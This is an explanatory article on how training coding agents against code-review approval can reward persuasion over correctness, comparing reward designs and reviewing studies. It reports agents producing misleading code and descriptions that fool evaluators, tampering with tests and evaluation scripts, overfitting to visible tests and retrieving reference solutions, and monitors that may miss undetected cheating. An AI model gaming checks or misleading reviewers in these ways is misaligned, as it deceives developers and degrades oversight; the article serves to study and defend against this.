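# Training Coding Agents So That Code-Review Rewards Track Correctness, Not Persuasion

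## Why review approval can reward persuasion

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a code repository and run commands in it. Given a task, such as a bug report, it produces a code change. Software teams rarely accept a change on its author's word, so the agent submits it as a pull request (PR), a proposed code change that a second party examines before anyone merges it into the shared code. A PR consists of a patch, which is the code change itself, and a description, which is everything the agent writes about the patch, including the PR's title and body, the commit messages and the final summary. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, approves the PR, asks for changes or rejects it.

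Developers who train coding agents have good reason to want code-review verdicts as a training signal. A test can show that a function returns the right value, but not whether the next programmer will be able to maintain it, which reviewers routinely judge. However, a verdict reflects what the reviewer came to believe about a patch. An agent can change that belief by writing better code, but also by writing code that only looks better or by describing bad code well. Approval gaming is learned behaviour that raises the chance of approval without raising the chance that the patch is correct.

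### From a patch to a number

*Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of its cloud-based coding agent, describes how the agent gets from a task to a proposed patch. When a user types a task, the system opens an isolated container with the repository already inside. The agent edits files and runs test suites, linters (programs that flag style problems and likely mistakes) and type checkers, usually for one to thirty minutes, and then commits its changes. The user can read the result, ask for revisions or open a PR on GitHub. OpenAI trained the first version's model, codex-1, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, so that its code "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences" and so that it reruns tests until they pass. The announcement does not explain how those preferences entered the reward. *OpenAI Codex Team*, a summary by the venture firm Sequoia Capital of an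 interview with the developers, lists proper PR descriptions among the things the training had to teach. Teaching this is reasonable because reviewers need to know what a patch is for, but a policy would need the same skill to persuade them to approve a bad patch.

Code reviewers are now often models. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that Codex alone created more than 400,000 PRs in two months, and that code review agents now routinely screen such PRs. For 12 of the 13 review agents in that study, the average share of useful signal in the comments was below 60%. PRs reviewed only by agents were merged 45.2% of the time, compared with 68.4% for PRs reviewed only by humans, though the two groups may well have differed in other respects. Model reviewers are attractive for training because reinforcement learning needs thousands of verdicts and people are slow.

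The simplest way to turn a verdict into a reward is to give 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, sorts the rewards in this field by source. Some come from tools such as compilers and tests, some from comparison with a reference answer, and some from learned evaluators. A model reviewer's verdict belongs to the last group. Whatever the source, a single number has to represent several goals. A program can pass its tests and still have a security hole, or behave correctly and be unreadable. Masud and colleagues add that a learned evaluator may drift as the underlying models change, whereas a compiler's result doesn't depend on a model.

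Reinforcement learning then makes whatever earned the number more frequent. The agent in training is called the policy, because mathematically it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. In one common scheme, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the policy attempts the same task several times, the reviewer scores each attempt, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. Leaving out refinements, the update to the policy's parameters θ is proportional to

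Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where x is the task, yᵢ is the i-th attempt, rᵢ its reward, r̄ the average reward of the group, and π(yᵢ | x) the probability that the policy gives to that attempt. The gradient term is the direction in which to move θ so that the attempt becomes more probable. Attempts that score above the average therefore become more likely and attempts below it less likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method, usually gets its point of comparison from a second network that estimates the expected reward, and it clips each update so that no single batch moves the policy very far.

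Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a bug fix and the reviewer approves two of them. One is correct, and the other is wrong but comes with a confident note that all edge cases now pass. The average reward is 0.5, so both approved attempts get a weight of +0.5. If the description is part of the output yᵢ, the update strengthens the confident note as much as the correct fix, because the formula has no term for why an attempt scored well. Over many thousands of tasks, any habit that correlates with approval will spread, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

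### Three rewards and a programming experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure this in code. The paper is useful largely because it separates three quantities that the phrase "human feedback" tends to blur in discussions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). R* is true correctness, which is what the developer wants. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, so it is impractical to compute for every training attempt. R_human is the approval of one person with limited time, who takes shortcuts and misses subtle errors. R_train is the automatic stand-in that the training loop optimises. It is easier to compute, and is most often a model that imitates past human judgements.

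The hypothesis follows because a policy that optimises R_train will exploit any difference between R_train and R*. If R_train has inherited its weaknesses from people, the same tricks may work on people too. That would be worse than fooling R_train alone, because people discard outputs that look bad to them.

Detecting this requires measuring R* with evidence the agent cannot influence, such as hidden tests (which the agent can neither read nor edit while it works), a reproduced failure, or an untimed expert audit. Verified correctness is correctness established by such evidence. Wen and colleagues used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them.

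Their policy was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, which they first fine-tuned to imitate the benchmark's reference solutions and then trained with PPO. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they based the stand-in on how evaluators behaved in a pilot study. Those evaluators mostly judged a program by writing simple tests, 2.4 on average, and seeing whether it passed. The team therefore set R_train to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the initial model passed. R_train had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation of human verdicts with each other (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness with human verdicts (0.49).

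Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes per program, could write their own test cases and run the code, and earned up to $9 for a correct, confident decision. On a sample of 250 problems, human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. If correctness was flat, the similar increases in approval and error imply that nearly all of the additional approvals went to incorrect programs.

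The most telling change was in the share of incorrect patches that the reviewer approves, called the false approval rate below. On the problems that both versions of the model had got wrong, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Lack of effort by the evaluators does not explain the rise, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

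The evaluators saw only a problem and a piece of code, so whatever misled them was in the code. Incorrect programs from the initial model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five, although the model had never seen those particular tests. The trained model's incorrect programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on testing, where the trained model was strongest. These programs contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the initial model's passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator tried.

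This training loop did not use reviewers' verdicts. The policy learned to pass two easy tests, and human approval came with that. The result is therefore partly an example of gaming tests, and it supports a claim about review rewards only to the extent that reviewers check code the way these students did. A control experiment does give that claim some support. When the team trained a model on R*, rewarding only programs that passed every test, correctness improved and the false approval rate rose far less.

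Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the paper's code and raised serious doubts about part of the paper. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, is a blog post published through ICLR, the machine-learning conference where the original paper appeared. They mainly criticize the paper's other experiment, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The reward model received none of the story, and in 86–88% of cases the policy's passage did not contain enough to determine the answer, so the policy could learn little besides persuasion. When the critics gave the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer model and revised the prompts, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. The reward hacking had already disappeared with the newer model and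 revised prompts alone, so the original effect looks fragile.

The programming experiment has similar but milder faults. The training code truncated roughly 30–35% of the problem statements and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have pushed it towards dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment or the human study. In the version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the faults accounted for most of the programming effect. Wen and colleagues reply there that truncation is common in popular training frameworks, and that they withheld the story to imitate a judge too hurried to read it. Even so, the story experiment does not test ordinary RLHF, as readers had thought it did. The programming result holds up better, partly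 because of the control. If the run on R* had the same token limits, as seems likely, truncation alone cannot explain why the other run fooled people so much more.

The study's model had seven billion parameters and wrote single programs for contest problems, whereas agents today change whole repositories and their reviewers usually read a description as well. The comparison also rests on ten evaluators, and the rise in their individual error rates only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The 18-point figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for today's agents. The study is still relevant to them because it shows that people who can run the code, and have a financial stake in the answer, may become worse judges of a policy as it trains on an imitation of their own checks.

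Evidence from outside programming suggests that training a coding agent on review approval might make its PR descriptions more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the paper's Marketplace benchmark, training also raised the frequency of all four kinds of misleading language the study counted, any of which could appear in a PR description: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to leave a false impression).

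### Approval errs in both directions

Reviewers can approve bad patches, but on real PRs they also reject good ones, or at least often decide for reasons other than the code. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) manually inspected 717 closed PRs that agents had submitted to open-source GitHub projects with at least 500 stars. Two annotators coded each case from its comments, test results and commit history.

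Of the 353 rejected PRs, only 126 (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's remark that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) were rejected for workflow reasons, where the PR duplicated another, had been superseded by a different change, or had been inactive for too long. The annotators could find no reason for the remaining 117 (33.1%), often because a maintainer had closed the PR without comment. Assigning a reward of 0 to every closed PR would treat all 353 patches as bad, though the evidence supports this for only about a third of them.

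Reviewers explicitly helped fix the patch in 56 of the 364 merged PRs (15.4%). In half of these, they gave feedback and the agent revised its work; in the other half, they pushed their own commits. Their help often concerned missing tests, build configuration or the project's conventions, and less often the core of the change. Still, a reward of 1 for a PR that the reviewer repaired credits the policy with the reviewer's work. Another 288 PRs (79.1%) were merged with no visible feedback loop, which could mean that the patches were good or that the reviewers barely looked. Peralta and colleagues did not test whether the merged code was correct, so their study cannot provide a false approval rate.

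The mix also varied widely between agents. Reviewers visibly took part in 29 of the 49 merged PRs from GitHub's Copilot, but in only 1 of the 167 from Codex. Among rejected PRs from Devin, another coding agent, workflow closures (45.1%) were nearly twice as common as clear failures (24.2%), while among those from Codex, clear failures were much more common than workflow closures. Some of this variation comes from the repositories each agent worked in. A reward based on merge decisions would reflect those differences along with any difference in skill.

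Reward errors are more dangerous in training when the policy can influence them. If a maintainer closes a PR because a colleague has already fixed the bug, the policy gets a misleading 0, but almost no change to the patch or its description would have prevented that. Errors like this slow learning and waste data, but they don't teach the policy to persuade. When an error depends on how a patch looks or reads, the update rule will reinforce whatever presentation wins approval, even if the patch is wrong.

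Public data weakly suggest that a pull request's presentation is associated with its acceptance. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict, from information available at submission, whether a pull request would be merged. In their random forest, the lengths of the description's body and the title ranked above most measures of the size of the change. The evidence is weak because the model's AUC was only 0.676, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, and a baseline that always predicted a merge did almost as well on the study's headline accuracy measure. Pansuriya and colleagues also warn against a causal reading, and a long description may simply accompany a carefully made patch. But length is about the easiest thing for a policy to change, and training on review verdicts would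 in effect test whether changing it increases approval.

### One hundred patches

A small invented example makes the arithmetic plain. A policy submits 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. The reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones, and each approval pays 1. Training then lifts the false approval rate to 50% and changes nothing else. (The two false approval rates are close to those that Wen and colleagues measured; the other numbers are only convenient.)

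| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 54 | 54 |
| Correct and rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Incorrect and approved | 12 | 20 |
| Incorrect and rejected | 28 | 20 |
| Mean reward | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Share of approved patches that are correct | 82% | 73% |

The reward has risen by 0.08, but no patch has improved. Anyone who relies on the reviewer's approval to merge patches now merges 20 faulty ones instead of 12.

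In symbols, let c be the share of patches that are correct, a the approval rate for correct patches and f the false approval rate. The mean reward is

c·a + (1 − c)·f

which at the start is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. A policy has several ways to raise this. It can turn incorrect patches into correct ones, and each such patch adds a − f, or 0.6, to the expected number of approvals. To gain the same 0.08 honestly, the policy would have to repair about 13 of its 40 faulty patches. The reward curve would look identical, climbing from 0.66 to 0.74, but about 89% of the approved patches would then be correct instead of 73%. A developer who watches only the reward cannot tell these two training runs apart.

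Worse, gaming weakens the incentive to write correct patches. Once f reaches 50%, fixing a bad patch raises the expected reward by only 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, a third less than before. If f reached 90%, the reviewer would approve good and bad patches at the same rate, and fixing a bad patch would not raise the expected reward at all.

Persuasion is not always harmful on these numbers. The reviewer wrongly rejects six correct patches, and a policy that learned to explain them better could raise the mean reward by up to 0.06 and slightly raise the share of correct patches among those approved, to 83%. A designer would like to keep that gain, but the current reward gives the same credit for an approval won by a convincing falsehood. Workflow closures, by comparison, do little damage to the incentives. If maintainers closed a fifth of all PRs for reasons unrelated to their content, the mean reward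 would drop to about 0.53, but a correct patch would still be three times as likely to be approved as an incorrect one.

A designer can intervene at five points between the patch and the reward. The score can combine test results with the reviewer's verdict, so that a patch has to run correctly as well as convince the reviewer. The reviewer can judge the patch without seeing the agent's description, so the agent can persuade only through its code. A critic, a model or person whose task is to find faults in the patch, can report before the reviewer gives a verdict. The designer can also reduce the reward for each claim in the description that nobody can check, and withhold part of the reward until after the merge, when a revert or follow-up fix may show that the approval was a mistake.

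## Combining review scores with test results

An agent can write a description that persuades a reviewer to approve a broken patch, but the description can't make a failing test pass. This is why a reward might include an execution check, meaning any check that runs the code, such as a test suite, a build or a script that reproduces the reported bug. Let T be 1 if a patch passes this check and 0 if it fails. Let V be the reviewer's score, which may be a plain approval (1 or 0) or a number in between. Most published designs combine T and V into a single reward using a sum, a gate or a ranking.

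### Sum, gate and ranking

A weighted sum adds the scores:

r = w·T + (1 − w)·V

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the tests. The policy learns to satisfy both checks and, when it can't, to satisfy whichever is easier. A patch that fails its tests but wins approval still earns 1 − w.

A gated reward multiplies them:

r = T·V

When the test result T is multiplied by the review score V, the reviewer's preferences only matter among patches that pass. Masud and colleagues recommend putting correctness first in this way for code generation, citing Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only when the resulting code passes. But with T·V, a passing patch that the reviewer rejects gets 0, the same as a failing patch. A designer who doubts the reviewer can use T·(1 + V)/2 instead, which gives every passing patch at least half the maximum reward.

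Ranking gives the reviewer less power still. The tests alone decide which attempts at a task deserve positive credit, and the reviewer only decides how the passing attempts share it. In the update rule for GRPO, each attempt has a weight of rᵢ − r̄. If the tests are the only reward, every passing attempt in a group has the weight 1 − T̄ and every failing one −T̄, where T̄ is the share of the group that passes. Ranking leaves the failures alone and changes the weight of a passing attempt to

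(1 − T̄) · fᵢ / f̄

where fᵢ is a factor that falls with the attempt's rank and f̄ is the average factor among the passing attempts. Suppose two of four attempts pass, and the reviewer's ranking gives them factors of 1 and 0.4. Their weights change from +0.5 each to about +0.71 and +0.29, which still add up to 1.

The earlier example of 100 patches, 60 of them correct, can show how these rules affect persuasion. Suppose we add hidden tests that pass 95% of the correct patches and 20% of the incorrect ones. As before, training raises the false approval rate from 30% to 50% and changes nothing else. Assume for now that the tests and the reviewer make errors independently.

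| Reward | Mean before | Mean after | Gain from persuasion | Faulty patches to repair for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 0.660 | 0.740 | 0.080 | 13 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.655 | 0.695 | 0.040 | 6 |
| Gate | 0.537 | 0.553 | 0.016 | 2 |

The sum halves the gain from persuasion only because it halves the weight on V. Under the gate, persuasion raises the reward only for incorrect patches that pass the tests. The gain is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.016, the product of the share of patches that are incorrect, the share of those that pass, and the rise in false approvals. Better tests reduce it further. Under ranking, persuasion cannot raise the mean reward, which equals the pass rate (0.65 here). However, 8 of the 65 patches that pass are incorrect, and any of these that look better than correct patches can still take credit from them.

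These averages make the sum look better than it is. On a hard task, all of the policy's attempts may fail the tests. T is then the same for the whole group and cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, so the policy learns only from the reviewer's scores. The original form of GRPO also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the weight 1 − w too, so even a reviewer with 1% of the weight would determine everything the policy learns from those groups. A gate gives every attempt in such a group a 0, and the policy learns nothing from it. This is safer, but on difficult tasks it may waste most of the attempts. Designers who choose the sum often do so because they want a signal from these groups.

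A weighted sum can guarantee that no failing patch outscores a passing one if the weight on the tests exceeds the combined range of the other terms. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues built their reward this way in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), giving correctness a weight of 3.0 against a combined range of 2.6 for the other terms. They point out that this orders the rewards but doesn't determine whether the update reinforces or discourages each attempt, so when every patch in a group fails, some will still score above the group's average and be reinforced. When they lowered the weight on correctness, the policy became better at writing tests that catch bad patches, which the other terms rewarded, but its own success rate fell from 43.0% to 38.9%.

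### Why training makes the errors coincide

The sum's gain of 0.04 holds regardless of how the two kinds of error are related, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The gate's gain of 0.016 assumes the errors are independent, so that among incorrect patches, those that pass the tests are no more likely to be approved than those that fail.

If the reviewer approves half of the incorrect patches, a fifth of them pass the tests, and the two outcomes are independent, a tenth get through both. With complete overlap, every incorrect patch that passes the tests also convinces the reviewer, so a fifth get through. A policy that started at independence and ended at complete overlap would raise its mean reward under the gate from 0.537 to 0.593. That gain of 0.056 is larger than the gain under the sum, and it requires no additional incorrect patches to pass the tests.

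Tests and reviewers are likely to miss some of the same faults even before any training. An incorrect patch that passes a decent test suite usually has a subtle fault, perhaps one that only rare inputs trigger, and reviewers miss subtle faults too. If the bug report is ambiguous, the test writer and the reviewer may misread it in the same way. A reviewer who sees that the tests pass may also read the code less carefully.

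Training then adds to this overlap. Under a gate, an incorrect patch earns reward only if it passes both checks, so training makes the faults that both checks miss more frequent. Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests how this might look. Their policy trained on two easy tests, which amount to a weak execution check, and its incorrect programs then also passed the tests that the human evaluators wrote. A designer therefore needs to measure the share of incorrect patches that pass both checks, and to measure it again as the policy changes, because the separate error rates of the two checks are of little use.

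### What tests miss and what reviewers miss

The argument for combining the two checks is that they start out with different weaknesses. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues that people have screened for quality. Their agent made 26 attempts at each issue, and a verifier (a program or model that scores patches) chose one. At least one attempt was correct for 64.4% of the issues, so no verifier could do better than that.

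One verifier ran the repository's own tests and new ones that a second model wrote for the issue. The other was a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters that read the issue, the agent's working log and the patch, then estimated the probability that the patch was correct without running any code. Their success rates levelled off at almost the same level, 43.7% with tests and 42.8% without.

The test-based and test-free verifiers failed in different ways. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated the best-ranked correct patches from the best-ranked incorrect ones. Many of these tests did not reproduce the bug, or failed even on a known correct solution. On a small number of issues, up to a tenth of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. The test-free verifier drew finer distinctions but relied heavily on the agent's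 log. Without the log, its success rate dropped from 42.8% to 37.6%. Jain and colleagues examined one patch that the verifier wrongly accepted and found that most of the model's attention went to passages where the agent said that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases. But the log also contains evidence, such as command output, and removing only the agent's thoughts lowered the success rate by just 1.4 points. The verifier was therefore probably using both the agent's claims and the evidence.

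Together the verifiers reached 51.0%. The combined rule keeps only the patches with the highest review scores, then ranks those by the number of tests they pass, using the review score to break ties. The shortlist protects against toxic tests and accounts for 1.2 percentage points. But these results all come from selecting among patches, and no policy had trained against either verifier, so none had learned to exploit its weaknesses.

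METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the best evidence that rewarding tests alone, to avoid the reviewer's weaknesses, would leave out a lot. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge agents' patches as they would any other contribution. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. This estimate is adjusted for maintainers' inconsistency, which METR gauged by including human-written patches. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejected share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

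Maintainers rejected half of the passing patches, but not always because the code was incorrect. A summary of the study on daily.dev, a news aggregator, lists poor code quality among the reasons, along with damage to unrelated code and failures of the core function. Only the last two are clearly faults of correctness. METR also warns that the agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would. Still, training on test results alone gives full reward to every one of these rejected patches, so it cannot teach the policy to avoid what the maintainers objected to, whether that was a bug or an unreadable function.

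### Three designs in training

SWE-RM is a reward model that reads an agent's whole working log and scores the patch without running it. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, added this score, V, to the test result. A patch that passed the tests received 1 + V, and one that failed received V, minus 0.5 if the agent never finished. V lies between 0 and 1, so a failing patch can at best tie with a passing one. The trained policy solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for a policy trained on tests alone. That difference is 15 issues, with one attempt at each, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but the combined reward also did better on all four of the other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points.

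With the reward model alone, the policy improved quickly at first but did less well later, which the team attributes to inaccurate scores. The policy may have begun to exploit the reward model, though a merely noisy reward model could produce the same curve. It is also unclear how much SWE-RM measures beyond what tests already measure. It learned from examples that the team had labelled by running tests, and the benchmarks also count a patch as solved if it passes their tests. So the gain probably comes from a denser signal about passing tests, and it isn't evidence of improvement in the qualities that METR's maintainers found missing.

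The more transferable finding is that a reviewer can be good at picking the best attempt and still be a poor reward for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of their reward model that raised the success rate by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when used to select from many attempts. When used as the reward for training, one produced steady learning, but training with the other became unstable and collapsed. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score. A reviewer that gave one correct attempt 0.99 and all the others 0.90, right or wrong, would always select a correct attempt, but an agent would learn almost nothing from its scores because they wouldn't separate the other correct attempts from the wrong ones.

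The difference between the two models showed up in their AUC and calibration. AUC, here the probability that a correct attempt scores higher than an incorrect one, differed by 0.095. Calibration is how closely scores match the actual rate of correctness, so 90% of attempts scored 0.9 should be correct. The better model's calibration error was a third of the other's. In the final comparison, a policy trained on a poorly calibrated reward model solved 21.0% of a multilingual benchmark, compared with 33.0% for one trained on SWE-RM alone. A designer can measure AUC and calibration on labelled patches before training begins. Neither shows how accurate the reviewer will remain once a policy starts to exploit its mistakes.

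In *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) left test results out of the reward. Their verifier, R4P, reads an issue and four candidate patches side by side and lists the ones it considers correct. It judged 72.2% of 1,340 patches correctly. An agent trained only on R4P's verdicts improved by ten percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, to 26.2%. Because the benchmark's tests weren't part of the reward, this gain shows that the agent had become better at writing patches that work. Approval and correctness rose together for the few hundred steps of this run. However, the agent started from a low level, where real improvement is comparatively easy. Xu and colleagues warn that a fixed verifier's verdicts may stop matching true quality as the agent gets stronger.

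Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, approved 57% of incorrect patches when it judged them one at a time, but 24% when it saw four together. Seeing a correct patch beside an incorrect one may make a missing case easier to notice. However, comparison also raised the share of correct patches it wrongly rejected from 9% to 29%.

*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the ranking rule described above at industrial scale, in a method called Gagar. The policy, a version of Xiaomi's 310-billion-parameter MiMo-V2.6-Flash, made 16 attempts at each task. A grading model then received all of them in a shared workspace with the repository, the logs and the test results. It could inspect the code and run further checks before ranking the attempts that had passed. The grader considered whether the approach suited the problem,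 how precise and small the change was, what side effects it had, and whether it fit the conventions of the codebase. It had to cite evidence for any criticism. It also looked for attempts that relied on a leaked or external solution, which received a reward of zero.

The baseline trained on test results alone. Its success rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, fell from 58.5% at step 20 to 50.2% at step 28, when the team stopped the run. Gagar was at 62.2% by then and later peaked at 63.4%. Much of the headline 12-point difference at step 28 therefore comes from the baseline's decline, and Gagar's lead over the baseline's step-20 score is about four points. Keeping the total credit constant also mattered. When the team reduced the weight of lower-ranked patches without returning that credit to the others, the policy's attempts grew much longer and its results became erratic.

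Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, a different model from the grader, rate solutions to 30 tasks, and it gave those from the Gagar policy a higher average score, 4.03 to 3.70. But it used the same five criteria that the grader had rewarded, so this evaluation might not have detected it if the policy had learned to make patches look precise and minimal to a model. A blind trial with maintainers would be better evidence of whether Gagar makes patches more acceptable to them.

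Under the ranking rule, the lowest factor for a passing patch in this configuration is 0.2, so the patch keeps some positive weight unless the grader confirms that the agent cheated. Grading a patch as certainly wrong can therefore make the policy learn less from it, but cannot make the policy avoid it. A gate could make the policy avoid such patches, but that would require trusting the reviewer's rejections.

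### Loopholes in the tests

All of these rules depend on T being informative about correctness. If a policy can pass the tests without solving the problem, a gate will reward it for doing so, and the reviewer may well be less suspicious of a patch that passes.

The most common weakness of tests is thin coverage. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, so a patch can pass by handling those and nothing else. If the tests in the worked example passed 40% of incorrect patches instead of 20%, the gain from persuasion under the gate would double to 0.032. Hiding the tests keeps the agent from writing code around specific cases, but it doesn't make them cover more behaviour.

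Other tests check for something the task didn't specify. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an audit of coding benchmarks, explains why this is common. Most benchmark tests come from real pull requests, where developers wrote them to confirm one particular change rather than to define every acceptable solution. A correct patch may fail because it uses a different function name. If the tests act as a gate, a good review can't make up for that failure, and the policy learns to guess what the original author did.

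Alibaba's Qwen Team tried to remove such tasks before training. Its study of rewards for coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), describes instructions that refer to private Slack discussions and tests that require a typo as the expected output. The team built a judge model that explores each task's repository and decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. Clarity was easier to judge than the match. On tasks that people had labelled, the best configuration for checking the match found 87% of the well-matched tasks, but about 24% of the tasks it accepted had unsuitable tests.

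Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks led to better results on two benchmarks and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks that the model never solved contained far more low-quality examples than the rest, so some of the problems that seemed hardest were actually broken. Because every attempt at these tasks fails the tests, a weighted sum ranks the attempts by review score alone.

### Edited tests and retrieved solutions

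An agent with access to a repository may write a patch that happens to satisfy weak tests, but it may also edit the tests, alter the scripts that run them, or search for the original fix and copy it. The obvious defence is to restore the original tests before scoring and keep the hidden ones outside the agent's environment. The Qwen Team also removed later commits, which might contain the solution, from each repository's history and cut off network access where the task didn't require it. It then reviewed what its model, Qwen-Turbo, did in the hardened environments.

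| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
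| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, which suggests that the hardening had removed most of the benefit of tampering. The pass rate could also be lower because a policy may tamper mainly on tasks it cannot solve. Attempts that retrieved the solution clearly passed more often. Cleaning up the repository cannot entirely prevent retrieval if the agent needs the internet for legitimate reasons.

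The team therefore added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt, including its commands, network requests and file edits. If the record shows a known trick, such as opening the original pull request, the monitor reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model checks new attempts for unfamiliar tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. These updates are needed because a stronger policy will find shortcuts that no one had listed at the start.

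*The Verification Horizon* reports the effect as averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The share of attempts that passed the tests and triggered the monitor fell from 28.57% without monitoring to 0.56% with it. The share that passed without triggering the monitor, which the team calls clean, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred the policy that cheated.

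The size of the improvement is less certain than these figures suggest, because the monitor that penalised the policy during training was also used to decide which solutions count as clean. A policy that had stopped cheating would get the same score as one that had learned to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The regular updates to the list reduce this problem, but measuring it would require a separate audit of the "clean" solutions.

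### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Many agents write a test for their own patch and report that it passes. This is not a reliable execution check, even when a task comes without tests, because an agent that has misunderstood the bug will usually build the same misunderstanding into its test. Mohsin and colleagues repeatedly asked an agent to audit its own patches, and it changed nothing in 78% to 85% of the audits. Before training, their model's median test contained no assertions (statements that compare a result with an expected value), so it would pass for any patch that ran without crashing.

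A simple safeguard is to run the same test with and without the patch, and to give no credit if it passes both times, because it hasn't detected the bug. Mohsin and colleagues used this comparison to guide an agent's search for a fix. The agent solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for simply making eight attempts, and took about half as many steps.

They then trained the model to write stricter tests. For each task, the model writes a patch and a test, and the system generates deliberately faulty variants of the patch. Hidden reference tests confirm which variants are wrong, and the model earns reward for each of these that its own test catches. (Models trained to produce counterexamples to other agents' patches build on a similar idea.) On a fixed set of patches, the model's tests accepted 27% of the incorrect ones before this stage and 12.6% after it.

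These tests are still too weak to act as a gate. After training, only 41.7% of the patches that passed them were correct, up from 26.8%. They caught 91% of faults of the kinds used in training, but 74% of real mistakes from other models. Such tests would also become unreliable if they were used as the reward, because a policy rewarded for passing its own tests has an incentive to write easy ones. This training worked because reference tests determined which variants were wrong.

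### Judges that read code and judges that use it

For some tasks, a fixed test suite measures little of what matters. A web page may load without errors and still have a broken menu or an illegible layout. The Qwen Team compared judge models as rewards for this kind of task, and its results are the closest in this section to a direct observation of approval gaming during training. Its static judges used screenshots of the page and, in one version, the source code too. An interactive judge planned clicks, scrolls and form entries, had a browser carry them out, and scored recordings of what happened.

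Under the static judges, the policy learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its scores. Under the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and the policy did better on the test tasks. *The Verification Horizon* attributes this to the interactive judge scoring the page's behaviour. That explanation is plausible, but this judge also receives the source code, so impressive-looking code could still raise the score.

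A validation study would not have predicted the problem. With a detailed checklist, a static judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as human evaluators, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.91. Like the two reward models in the SWE-RM experiments, it looked reliable on a fixed set of outputs, but training shifted the outputs toward the kinds it judged least reliably.

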